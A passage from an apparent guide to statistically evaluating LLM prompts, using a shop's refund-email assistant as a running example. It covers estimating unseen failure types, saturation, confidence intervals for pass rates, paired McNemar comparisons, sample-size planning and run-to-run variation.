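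Four of the builder's 12 failures are each the only example of their type, so about a third of future failures should be of a new type. Since 12% of the emails failed, roughly 4% of future emails should fail in a way that isn't on the list.

This works because, if someone shuffles the 12 notes and reads them one at a time, the last note adds a new type of failure only if no other note has that type. Four of the 12 notes are the only ones of their type, so the chance that the last note adds a new type is four in 12. The next failure should be new about as often.

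The mathematics is nearly as simple. If a failure type makes up a share q of all failures, it appears exactly once among n failures with probability nq(1 − q)^(n−1). Adding this up over all types and dividing by n gives:

expected share of one-off types = sum of q(1 − q)^(n−1)

Each term on the right is the chance that the first n − 1 failures miss a type and the nth belongs to it, so the sum is the chance that the nth failure is of a new type. *Forking* (2026), a study of overfitting, gives the same identity for the tokens that can follow a piece of text. The estimate is always one failure behind, because it applies to the nth failure instead of the one after it. This hardly matters with 12 failures, but with a single failure the estimate is always 100%.

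Researchers have used the method in related fields. In fuzzing, security researchers feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs, and *STADS* (2018) applies the method to estimate the chance that the next input will reveal something new. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to conditions that a machine learning system has encountered too rarely to handle reliably.

With only 12 failures, the shop's estimate is very rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews a general guarantee on the method's error. For 12 failures, that guarantee allows an error of more than 60 percentage points at 95% confidence. The actual error is likely to be much smaller, but the estimate could easily be off by 20 points.

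The estimate also depends on how the builder groups the notes. If the builder groups the tracking number with the older orders as "wrong number", and the photo with the second refund as "missing number", the missed request is the only one-off left. The estimate then drops from 33% to 8%, though the builder has read no new outputs. Broad groups make the list look more complete, but they can hide failures that need different fixes, as the photo and the second refund probably do.

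Problems seen only once can add to what a fitted curve shows, as in a case from Nielsen and Landauer. Fifteen people tested an office package and revealed 145 problems, 76 of which the researchers saw with only one person. The fitted curve put the total at 166, leaving 21 problems to find, and implied that a sixteenth person would reveal two or three of them. The Good–Turing method divides the 76 problems seen once by the 15 people, which gives an estimate of about five. This gap is expected if some problems are much harder to find than others, because the curve uses one average difficulty for all of them.

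### When "nothing new" is a reason to stop

Husain and Shankar call the point where reading stops adding anything "theoretical saturation", a term from social science. Glaser and Strauss introduced it in 1967 for researchers building theories from qualitative data, according to *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020). Van der Maden and colleagues stopped interviewing practitioners for much the same reason, once the patterns had become repetitive.

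Researchers often say that they have reached saturation without showing how they know. Guest and colleagues propose a simple check for interviews. They count the themes in the first four to six interviews, then count the new themes in each later run of two or three. A researcher can stop when the new themes in a run amount to no more than 5% of the first count or, for a stricter test, when a run adds none. Guest and colleagues warn that meeting either threshold doesn't guarantee saturation.

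When failures are rare, a short run of outputs with nothing new is weak evidence that no other kinds of failure remain. If 4% of the shop's emails fail in ways the builder hasn't seen, there is a 44% chance that the next 20 will show none of them. A builder who keeps reading until 20 emails in a row show no new kind of failure also gets many chances to stop at a lucky run.

Until recently, nobody had measured how quickly a list of language model failures fills up. In May 2026, *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) noted that existing lists gave only final totals, and called for a test that compares sample size with the number of types found. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), from October, has results of this kind for systems in which several models work together. The researchers had 3,211 failed traces, sorted into six broad categories, 11 narrower ones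 and 26 detailed types. They drew random samples of different sizes, ten times for each size:

| Failed traces in the sample | Detailed types found |
|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% |
| 200 | 91.9% |
| 500 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% |

Fifty traces were enough to find every broad and narrower category. Very rare types, such as misreading a tool's output or refusing to revise an answer, took the longest to appear. This is encouraging for a builder who wants to know what to fix first.

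The percentages are probably somewhat too high, because the full set contains all the known types by definition. Guest and colleagues criticise earlier interview studies for the same circularity. The 50 examples were also all failures. At the shop's failure rate of 12%, the builder would have to read more than 400 emails to collect that many. Husain and Shankar's pool of 100 traces will therefore reveal much less about a product that usually works than about one that usually fails.

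How long saturation takes also depends on the subject. Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018) analysed 28 sets of interviews in *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*. In each set, people listed everything they could think of on a topic, such as fruits or things that mothers do. The researchers estimated how many interviews it would take before another person added fewer than one new item. The median estimate was 75, with a range of 15 to 194. Even so, ten people giving full lists named 95% of the most prominent items. That share fell to 53% when the researchers counted only three answers per person.

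Weller and colleagues were surprised to find that saturation came sooner when people gave less information. The same could happen with error analysis. A tired builder who writes "wrong number" beside every bad output will soon stop finding new types of failure, and may conclude that the list is complete.

These calculations also hold only if the mail stays the same, so they don't cover failures on new topics such as gift cards. Editing the prompt or switching models can create new failures too, so Husain and Shankar recommend repeating the analysis after such changes, and always after a surge in complaints.

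Using an agent to flag failures creates another problem for the stopping rule, because any program that does this mostly finds kinds already identified. In a demonstration by Shankar, the agent also looks for new kinds, but its search relies on guesses about what they might look like. The list may therefore be incomplete even when the agent keeps suggesting only familiar kinds.

Good–Turing estimates become unreliable in the same situation. Suppose the agent finds a second example of each of the shop's four one-off types. The builder now has 16 failures and no one-off types, so the estimate falls from 33% to zero. But the agent was looking for those four types, so finding more of them gives no information about types the builder hasn't seen.

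The agent can still save the builder a lot of reading by finding a second and third example of a failure, which help define it. But the builder should use random emails to decide when to stop. Once the agent has no more suggestions, the builder could read another 30 emails at random and keep going if they reveal a failure that matters.

### Evidence that error analysis improves products

Most of the evidence comes from people who practise or teach the method. *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) draws on consulting work with more than 30 companies and describes error analysis as consistently the best return on effort. Its main example is Nurture Boss, which makes an AI assistant for the apartment industry. The team read dozens of conversations, wrote notes and had a language model group them. Three issues accounted for over 60% of the problems: awkward conversation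 flow, failure to hand over to a person, and trouble with rescheduling.

The assistant failed 66% of the time on requests such as booking a tour "two weeks from now". The team sorted these failures, wrote tests for them and worked on the problem until the success rate rose from 33% to 95%.

An improvement that large is unlikely to be luck unless there were very few tests. Husain does not say how many there were, or whether the 95% came from new conversations or from the examples the team had used to fix the problem. The failure was also so common that almost any reading would have found it, since five random requests of this kind would include at least one failure more than 99% of the time. The case is good evidence that teams should read their outputs, but weaker evidence for the formal steps of grouping failures, counting them and reading until no new kinds appear.

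Husain also says that teams with a well-designed tool for viewing their data work ten times faster than teams without one, but offers no measurements. He and Shankar sell a course on these methods, so they have a commercial interest in them. They do warn readers that the guide consists of "sharp opinions" rather than universal truths.

Research on tools for error analysis doesn't necessarily fill this gap. *CLEAR* (2025) presents a program that automatically finds recurring problems in a model's outputs. Participants in its user study filled in a questionnaire about how much they trusted the results and whether the tool gave them confidence in their understanding of the model. But people can feel more confident without their product getting any better. A stronger test would have some teams do error analysis and others spend the same time following up complaints, then compare their products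 on fresh inputs.

The shop hardly needs such a trial. Reading 100 short outputs took the builder a few hours and revealed four kinds of failure that the first 20 emails had missed. A trial would matter more to a company deciding how to divide a large budget. Husain and Shankar report spending 60% to 80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in their own projects.

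## What a count such as 17 out of 20 establishes

The first prompt's pass rate on the 20 emails in the spreadsheet is exactly 85%, but this is only an estimate of the true pass rate, which the shop cares about more. People often confuse the two. The US standards institute NIST warns in its *New Report* that common ways of analysing benchmarks may conflate different notions of a system's performance.

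### From a true pass rate to a count

Suppose the prompt has a true pass rate of p, and the builder draws 20 emails at random. Each email passes with probability p, whatever happens to the others. Any particular pattern of 17 passes and three failures has probability p^17 × (1 − p)^3, and there are 1,140 ways to choose which three emails fail. In general:

P(k passes out of n) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

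If the true pass rate is 85%, the number of passes among 20 emails follows a binomial distribution. The builder will count exactly 17 passes only 24% of the time. They will count 19 or 20 about 18% of the time, and 15 or fewer about 17% of the time.

The builder has the opposite problem, since they know the count but not the true pass rate. The same formula shows how easily different rates could produce a count of 17:

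| True pass rate | Chance of exactly 17 out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 1.2% |
| 70% | 7.2% |
| 80% | 20.5% |
| 90% | 19.0% |
| 95% | 6.0% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

A count of 17 out of 20 is good evidence against a true pass rate of 50% or 99%, but it barely distinguishes 80% from 90%. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible rates. If a method for calculating 95% intervals works properly, about 95% of the intervals it produces over many samples will contain the true pass rate. Statisticians call the share that actually contain it the method's coverage.

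### The textbook interval

If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, each verdict has a variance of p(1 − p), and the pass rate over n emails has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The builder doesn't know p, so the textbook method uses the observed pass rate, p̂, in its place. The result is the standard error:

SE = √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

95% interval = p̂ ± 1.96 × SE

The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this approach for language model benchmarks. The approach relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent draws roughly follows a bell curve.

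For 17 out of 20, the standard error is 0.080 and the interval runs from 69% to 101%, even though accuracy can't exceed 100%. For 20 out of 20, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Taken literally, this would mean that testing a prompt on 20 emails is enough to be certain it never fails.

The theorem's conditions are "fairly mild," as Anthropic, where Miller works, says in its summary of the paper, but the theorem is about large samples. A prompt with a true pass rate of 95% will pass all 20 emails 36% of the time, and the textbook interval will then have zero width and miss the true rate. Across all possible counts, the "95%" interval contains the true rate only 64% of the time.

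### Three better intervals

The Wilson interval, from 1927, still uses the bell curve but calculates the standard error differently. For each candidate value of p, it asks whether the observed pass rate is within 1.96 standard errors of p, using the standard error that p itself would produce. If the true rate were 64%, the standard error would be 0.107, so 85% would be almost exactly 1.96 standard errors away. That makes 64% the lower limit. Solving for both limits gives:

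centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)

With z = 1.96, 17 out of 20 gives a centre of 0.946/1.192 = 0.794 and a half-width of 0.154, so the interval is 64% to 95%. The centre is below the observed 85% because the formula moves it towards 50%, as if the builder had seen about two more passes and two more failures.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit is the rate at which a count of 17 or more would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which 17 or fewer would. Spreadsheet programs can calculate both from the beta distribution:

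lower limit = 2.5% point of Beta(k, n − k + 1)

upper limit = 97.5% point of Beta(k + 1, n − k)

For 17 out of 20, this method gives a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 97%. It guarantees coverage of at least 95%, so its intervals are usually wider than necessary.

A Bayesian starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each true pass rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. If every rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally plausible, the updated distribution, or posterior, is:

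Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

For the shop, the posterior is Beta(18, 4), and its middle 95% runs from 64% to 95%, about the same as the Wilson interval. The posterior also gives probabilities, such as a chance of about 15% that the true pass rate exceeds 90%. These depend on the prior, which here is uniform and so treats a pass rate of 5% as just as plausible as 85%. The builder probably never believed that, but a more opinionated prior would be harder to defend to a sceptical manager.

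| Passes out of 20 | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 83% to 100% |
| 19 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% | 75% to 100% |
| 18 | 77% to 103% | 70% to 97% | 68% to 99% |
| 17 | 69% to 101% | 64% to 95% | 62% to 97% |
| 16 | 62% to 98% | 58% to 92% | 56% to 94% |
| 15 | 56% to 94% | 53% to 89% | 51% to 91% |
| 12 | 39% to 81% | 39% to 78% | 36% to 81% |
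| 10 | 28% to 72% | 30% to 70% | 27% to 73% |
| 6 | 10% to 50% | 15% to 52% | 12% to 54% |

More emails narrow the interval, but slowly. Halving its width takes about four times as many. These are Wilson intervals for other sample sizes:

| Observed pass rate | 10 emails | 50 emails | 100 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72% to 100% | 93% to 100% | 96% to 100% |
| 90% | 60% to 98% | 79% to 96% | 83% to 94% |
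| 80% | 49% to 94% | 67% to 89% | 71% to 87% |
| 70% | 40% to 89% | 56% to 81% | 60% to 78% |

An 85% pass rate on 100 emails would give an interval of 77% to 91%. The builder found 88 out of 100 during error analysis, which gives an interval of 80% to 93% and is consistent with the earlier 17 out of 20.

Someone without software can get a close approximation by adding two passes and two failures to the count, then using the textbook formula. The shop's 17 out of 20 becomes 19 out of 24, which gives an interval of 63% to 95%. This is a simplified version of the Agresti–Coull interval, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) prefers because it is intuitive and has high coverage. The paper also finds the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals reasonable. Wilson's coverage can fall just below 90%, for example with 11 items and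 a true pass rate of 95%, but it is usually within 2.5 percentage points of its target.

### The dispute over textbook intervals

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested these methods on simulated evaluations with known true pass rates. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of verdicts at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000 simulated evaluations. They repeated the exercise five times and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate.

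The textbook intervals did badly on small sets, and even with 100 items the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals did poorly too. To make one, a program repeatedly draws 20 verdicts from the builder's 20, with replacement, and measures how much the pass rate varies. If all 20 verdicts are passes, every redraw also gives 20 out of 20, so the interval again has no width.

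Coverage of the Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to the target at every sample size. The test slightly favored the Beta posterior, because the researchers drew the true rates from the same flat distribution used as its prior. When they tried other distributions, its coverage was generally still at least as good as the textbook interval's.

The same faults appear in real results. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, has a 20-question test in which a model spells words by calling tools, one for each of the 26 letters. When Bowyer and colleagues calculated textbook intervals for models on this test, some extended below 0% or above 100%, and others had zero width.

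Bowyer and colleagues cite Miller's paper as an example of the approach they oppose, but they disagree with Miller less than this suggests. Miller says the theorem applies when there are many questions, and suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. In one of Miller's invented examples, a model scores 83.6% on a benchmark with 164 questions. The textbook interval is 78% to 89% and the Wilson interval is 77% to 88%, so the choice between them hardly matters. Bowyer and colleagues accept that textbook methods work on benchmarks with thousands of questions. They decline to name an exact size at which those methods become safe, because it depends on the context, and argue that people might as well use methods that work at any size.

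Later work on small samples mostly supports them on single pass rates. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran new simulations with 12 true pass rates from 2% to 98%. (Arawjo also co-wrote the study that named criteria drift.) The 95% intervals had these coverages:

| Items | Textbook | Bootstrap | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69% | 69% | 96% |
| 30 | 80% | 80% | 96% |
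| 50 | 88% | 88% | 95% |
| 100 | 91% | 91% | 95% |

These figures make the textbook interval look especially bad because many of the simulated rates were close to 0% or 100%, where it does worst. On small samples drawn from real benchmark results, its coverage with 15 items was 85%. But a prompt good enough to use will usually have a pass rate near 100%, so the simulated figures may be more relevant to a builder.

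Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail data and strongly advises against the bootstrap for fewer than 100 items. He disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues about the separate problem of how to compare two models on the same questions. Miller's methods are still used, and *evalci* (2026) packages them in a small free library for people who run benchmarks.

Researchers differ on how many examples are needed to report an interval. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, a cutoff that he says is only loosely based on his simulations. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on agents that operate computers, says the Wilson interval works well with as few as three attempts. For three passes out of three, that interval would be 44% to 100%. It seems worth reporting, since someone who saw only the three passes might conclude that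 the prompt was perfect.

### When nothing fails

If all 20 emails pass, the builder may want to know how high the failure rate could still be. Suppose the true failure rate is f. As with the failure types in error analysis, the chance that n random emails all avoid it is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

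Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 20 emails it gives 15%, and the exact answer is 14%. If the shop receives 1,000 emails a month, a perfect score on 20 is compatible with about 140 mistakes a month.

The Wilson interval for 20 out of 20 allows a failure rate of up to 16%, slightly more than the 15% given by the rule of three. It is higher because a 95% interval normally leaves 2.5% for error at each end, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% at one end.

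Under the same rule, the builder would need 29 emails with no failures to rule out a failure rate of 10%, and 59 to rule out 5%. With one failure, the builder would need more.

The same calculation also applies to a single kind of failure. If none of the 20 outputs gives a tracking number in place of an order number, that mistake could still affect up to 14% of emails. Unsurprisingly, the builder found one such case in the sample of 100.

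### Five emails from one customer

All these formulas assume that each email is drawn independently. Suppose the 20 emails come from four customers who wrote five each. One customer always mentions an older order, and all three failures are in that customer's emails. The builder has then learned only that the prompt works for three customers and often fails for the fourth.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors for benchmarks with related questions. For each group, the builder adds up how far every verdict is from the average, then squares the total:

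clustered SE = √(sum of squared group totals) / n

Each customer with five passes has a total deviation from the 0.85 pass rate of 5 × 0.15 = 0.75. The customer with three failures has 2 × 0.15 − 3 × 0.85 = −2.25. The squares of these customer totals add up to 6.75, so the clustered standard error is √6.75/20, or 13 percentage points, compared with 8 if the emails were independent. By this measure, the 20 emails give about as much precision as seven or eight independent ones.

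With only four customers, the formula is unreliable. If three customers had one failure each, it would give a standard error of about 4 points, making the related emails look more informative than separate ones. In simulations with related questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors also gave poor coverage on small sets. Only a Bayesian method that gave each group its own pass rate did well at every size. It would be easier for the shop to take one email from each customer.

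The effect can be large even in big benchmarks. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. Miller found that clustering made its standard error about three times larger. Since precision grows with the square root of the sample size, those questions carry about as much information as 1,000 unrelated ones. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of models playing games, many trials shared the same prompt, game and history. Allowing for this overlap made the intervals for individual models a median of 4.1 times wider than the Wilson intervals.

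Builders who run a prompt several times can easily mistake the extra outputs for extra examples. Five runs on the same 20 emails produce 100 outputs but still test only 20 emails. The extra runs help average out variation between runs, but they don't show how the prompt handles emails from other customers. Putting 85 out of 100 into the Wilson formula would therefore make the result look much too precise.

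### What the interval leaves out

An interval reflects only the chance involved in which emails were picked. If the builder took them all from a complaints folder, adding a thousand more from that folder would only narrow the interval around what may be the wrong success rate for the shop's email as a whole.

Wrong labels have a similar effect. Suppose the true pass rate is 95%, but the checker fails 5% of the correct outputs and passes 20% of the incorrect ones. The expected score is then 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.20, or about 91%. As the number of emails grows, the interval narrows around 91% and eventually excludes the true 95%. With 20 emails, this four-point error is small compared with the interval's width, so the builder might do better to label another 20 than to argue over each borderline case.

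The interval also assumes that the future resembles the sample. It cannot allow for next month's gift cards or a new model.

The revised prompt's interval of 76% to 99% also doesn't account for the prompt having been tuned on the same 20 emails. Reporting "correct on 19 of the 20 emails we tuned it on" would be more honest than "95% accurate".

### Decisions that a wide interval can support

The builder rarely needs the exact pass rate to decide what to do. Even with an interval as wide as 64% to 95%, the choice may be the same at both ends.

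Suppose the first prompt had got only 6 of the 20 emails right. The interval would be 15% to 52%, and the builder could reject the prompt without labelling more emails. A prompt with a true pass rate of 80% would do this badly only about twice in a million tries. Even five failures in the first five emails would give an interval of 0% to 43%, which is usually enough to stop. But the builder should read some of the failures first. A program that compares answers might be marking every "#48213" wrong because of the "#", or the emails might be unusually hard, so that even a good prompt could get a low count.

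The 17 out of 20 can settle some questions too. At 1,000 emails a month, it implies somewhere between 50 and 360 wrong answers. Suppose a clerk checks every output, saving two minutes when it is right and losing one when it is wrong. Even with 360 wrong answers, the software would save about 21 hours a month and lose six, so it is worth using. If the software paid refunds without a check, even 50 mistakes a month might be far too many, and the shop could decide against it on the same evidence.

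Labeling more emails is worthwhile when the decision depends on where in the interval the true pass rate falls. If the shop needs a true pass rate of at least 80%, 17 out of 20 isn't enough to establish it. Neither is 170 out of 200, because the interval still reaches down to 79%. It would take about 250 emails with the same pass rate to put the whole interval above 80%. A builder who doesn't want to label that many could instead fix the prompt's most common mistake, then count again on new emails.

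## Comparing two prompts on the same examples

The first prompt got 17 of the 20 emails right and the revised prompt got 19. The builder can learn more by comparing the prompts email by email than by comparing their 95% intervals, which overlap heavily (64% to 95% and 76% to 99%). Each interval allows for the luck of drawing easy or hard emails, but both prompts ran on the same 20, so neither had an easier set.

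Suppose the revised prompt fixed all three of the first prompt's failures and broke one email that used to pass:

| | Revised prompt right | Revised prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt right | 16 | 1 |
| First prompt wrong | 3 | 0 |

The 16 emails that both prompts got right don't help the builder choose between the prompts. The other four are discordant examples, meaning that on each one, only one prompt was right. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that the effective sample size of such a comparison is the number of discordant examples, which here is four. If the builder added a thousand emails that both prompts got right, the estimated improvement would shrink from ten percentage points to 0.2, but the effective sample size and the evidence about which prompt is better would stay the same.

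### The exact McNemar test

If the two prompts were equally good, each discordant email would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. Four tosses can come out in 16 equally likely ways, and five of those have at least three heads. The chance that three or more of the four emails favour the revised prompt is therefore 5/16. A split this uneven in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so the test doubles the figure:

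p = 2 × 5/16 = 0.625

This is the exact McNemar test. The p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven if the prompts were equally good, not the chance that they are equally good. Here it is 0.625, so equally good prompts would often produce such a split. The Python library SciPy calculates the p-value with `binomtest(3, 4, 0.5)`, and *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses the same function to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama.

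If the revised prompt had instead fixed two emails and broken none, p would be 2 × 1/4 = 0.5, which is hardly better.

Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a difference significant. If all k discordant examples favour the same prompt, then:

p = 2 × (1/2)^k

Five such examples give 0.063 and six give 0.031, so the builder needs at least six. Every email that the new prompt breaks raises the requirement:

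| Emails broken | Fixes needed for p below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 |

The shop could not have reached p = 0.05 with these 20 emails, because the first prompt failed on only three of them. Even a perfect revision would have given p = 0.25.

Researchers who run comparisons of this size get similar results. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 rejected 15 of 20 flawed test items with the first prompt and 18 with the second. The second prompt led it to reject four items it had missed before and miss one it had rejected (p = 0.38). The 95% interval for the improvement ran from −7 to +37 percentage points. With the same two prompts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 18 rejections to 17, but five of its verdicts changed.

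Pairing makes a small test more sensitive. Suppose one prompt gets 10 of 20 emails right, and a second prompt gets the same 10 right plus six more. A paired test gives a p-value of 0.031. If the counts of 10 and 16 came from two different sets of 20 emails, the usual test for separate small samples (Fisher's exact test) would give 0.096. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which compared three prompts for classifying documents, warns that an unpaired test on paired data would be invalid as well as less powerful.

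### When weaker evidence is enough

A p-value of 0.625 is not a reason to keep the first prompt. The 0.05 threshold is meant to keep people from reporting differences that don't exist, but the builder isn't reporting a result yet. They only have to choose between two prompts that cost about the same to run.

Suppose the revised prompt fixes errors on 15% of all emails and introduces errors on 5%, a ten-point improvement. In a random sample of 20 emails, the difference would be statistically significant only about 3% of the time, so a builder who waits for significance would almost always keep the worse prompt. But the revised prompt would score higher than the first 78% of the time, tie 13% and score lower 9%, so picking the higher-scoring prompt would usually be the right choice.

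Bowyer and colleagues also tested methods for paired comparisons in their simulations and found that only the Bayesian ones gave reliable intervals on small sets. Bayesian methods also give the probability that one option is better. In a simple version, the builder assumes beforehand that every split of the discordant emails is equally plausible. Three fixes and one break then give an 81% chance that the revised prompt is better, and two fixes with no breaks give 88%. Both figures are somewhat too high because the builder wrote the revision to suit these emails.

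The builder can also read the discordant emails, which the test treats as interchangeable. If the two sentences added to the prompt were about old orders and general questions, and the three fixed emails are of exactly those kinds, the edit probably caused the fixes. If the broken email contains a clear refund request that the model now misses, the builder may prefer to repair the revised prompt before using it.

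Weak evidence is good enough when a wrong choice does little harm and is easy to undo. If a clerk checks every refund, the builder can try the revised prompt today and switch back tomorrow. Stronger evidence is worth collecting if the revised prompt costs three times as much to run, the software pays refunds by itself, or the builder wants to tell a manager that the revision is definitely better.

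### How many examples a difference needs

To plan a larger comparison, the builder can score each email +1 if only the revised prompt gets it right, −1 if only the first prompt does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the difference between the two pass rates, whose true value is d. Squaring the scores turns every discordant email into a 1 and every other email into a 0, so the average square is q, the share of emails that are discordant. The variance of one score is therefore q − d², and the average over n emails has a standard error of:

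SE = √((q − d²)/n)

For a result to be significant, the measured difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, the measured one would fall short half the time. Adding another 0.84 standard errors raises the chance of a significant result to 80%, which statisticians call 80% power. So d has to equal 2.8 standard errors, and since 2.8² is 7.84, rearranging gives:

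n = 7.84 (q − d²)/d²

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses an equivalent formula to check public leaderboards. These are the results for a few cases:

| True difference (d) | Discordant share (q) | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 40% | 27 |
| 20 points | 30% | 51 |
| 10 points | 20% | 149 |
| 5 points | 15% | 463 |
| 2 points | 10% | 1,952 |

In this table, halving the difference roughly triples the number of examples needed. The number would quadruple if the discordant share stayed the same, but similar prompts tend to disagree less often, and a given difference is easier to detect when there are fewer disagreements. For the same reason, *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* treats a 3.0-point gain from one method as more informative than a 3.5-point gain from another on the same number of questions.

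The formula uses a bell-curve approximation, so it overestimates the chance of detecting a difference in small samples. With 27 examples, the exact test has only about a 65% chance of detecting the 30-point difference, and it takes about 35 examples to reach 80%. The error is much smaller with hundreds of examples. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 items, the exact test had a median power of 76% where the formula predicted 80%.

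The 149 in the table agrees with a calculation in *Qistas* (2026), a plan for testing models for unfair treatment. If three out of four discordant examples favour one side, about 30 discordant examples are needed to detect the difference with 80% power. A true difference of ten points with 20% discordant gives the same three-to-one split, since 15% of emails favour one prompt and 5% favour the other, and about 30 of 149 emails would be discordant.

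Comparing prompts on separate sets of emails would take many more emails than comparing them on the same set. In 40 comparisons between models on public benchmarks, Kotawala found that the standard unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. Even with the paired formula, the benchmarks were too small to reliably detect any of the gaps of two points or less. For one such gap, 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, an approximate version of McNemar's test gave p = 0.049 and the exact version gave p = 0.054, so whether the gap was significant at the 0.05 level depended on which version was used.

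### Anthropic's argument for small samples

The arithmetic supports Anthropic's advice to start with 20 to 50 tasks, as long as early changes have large effects. A new prompt that breaks nothing must fix about 37% of all inputs to have an 80% chance of fixing at least six of 20 examples. With 50 examples, it must fix about 15%.

A prompt that starts with a 40% pass rate has room for large improvements. The apartment assistant's success on rescheduling requests rose from 33% to 95%, and a dozen examples would usually be enough to detect a jump of that size. An early edit can also have a small effect, which would probably not show up in 20 examples.

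At the shop, the first prompt already gets about 85% of emails right, so no revision can gain much more than 15 points. If the next edit raises accuracy by five points, the builder needs several hundred emails to detect the improvement reliably. Anthropic says that more mature agents may need larger and harder tests to detect smaller effects.

A builder can tell when a set has become too small by counting the current prompt's failures. If there are fewer than six, no new prompt can be significantly better on that set. The builder could add more random emails or look for harder ones. Harder emails produce more failures and usually more discordant examples, so fewer of them are needed, but the result applies only to hard emails.

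### Running the same prompt twice

A model can answer the same email differently on another run, so the verdicts counted above aren't fixed. Suppose the first prompt's three failures were all on borderline emails that it gets right half the time. If the builder reran the unchanged prompt, there would be a 50% chance of it getting at least two of those three right, which would raise the score from 17 to 19 or 20. A builder who had edited the prompt between runs would naturally credit the edit for the improvement.

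To see how much the results vary without any edit, the builder runs the first prompt twice on the same 20 emails and counts the emails on which the two runs disagree. If they disagree on three, then four disagreements between the old and new prompts are no sign that the edit did anything.

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) used this control on a larger scale. GPT-4.1, at temperature 0, judged which of two models had answered better on each of 500 prompts. Rerunning it with the same instructions moved the overall score by only about one point, but 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed between a win, a loss and a tie. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out. Close calls changed most often, with 43.4% of outcomes changing where the judge had called a tie overall, compared with about 5% where it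 had a strong preference.

Yorke then changed the instructions. When they told the judge to put accuracy first, 26.9% of the outcomes changed. That sounds like a strong effect of wording, but about 20% would have changed on a rerun anyway, which leaves 6.7 points for the new instructions. Asking for a verdict without any reasoning had a much bigger effect. It changed 41.6% of outcomes, 28.2 points more than reruns did, and lowered the overall score by about four points. (This version also dropped some other instructions, so the missing reasoning may not be the whole cause.)

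With enough examples, the effect of a prompt's wording can be clear. *FutureBench* (2026) tested four prompt wordings on 902 questions to measure how often models adopt a false answer from a passage they are given. One change of wording made all five models do this less often (p < 0.001 for each).

### How large the variation is

Agents vary a lot between runs, because an early difference can send them down another path. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. The best and worst runs with the same agent and settings were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart. Even at temperature 0, the standard deviation could exceed 1.5 points. If individual tasks are equally variable in a set of 20, its standard deviation would be five times as large, about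 7.5 points or one and a half tasks.

Scores on individual tasks can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) reports eight runs of a search program with the same random seed and starting samples. The language model's answers still varied, and 23 of the 120 tasks got different scores across runs, though the total stayed between 58 and 64.

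Results can vary far less between runs when a model extracts facts from a text than when it repairs software. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) used Claude models to find personal details in medical notes. One prompt, run five times at temperature 0, produced 310 to 329 false alarms per run, and its precision (the share of flagged details that were real) had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. The refund prompt's task is closer to this than to repairing software, so its results may be fairly stable too, but the builder should measure how much they vary. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against treating the spread of 2.2 to 6.0 points as a universal constant.

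Averaging over several runs reduces this kind of noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates it from the noise that comes from which questions happen to be in the test. In paired comparisons between models, the noise from rerunning was usually the larger of the two. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half of them:

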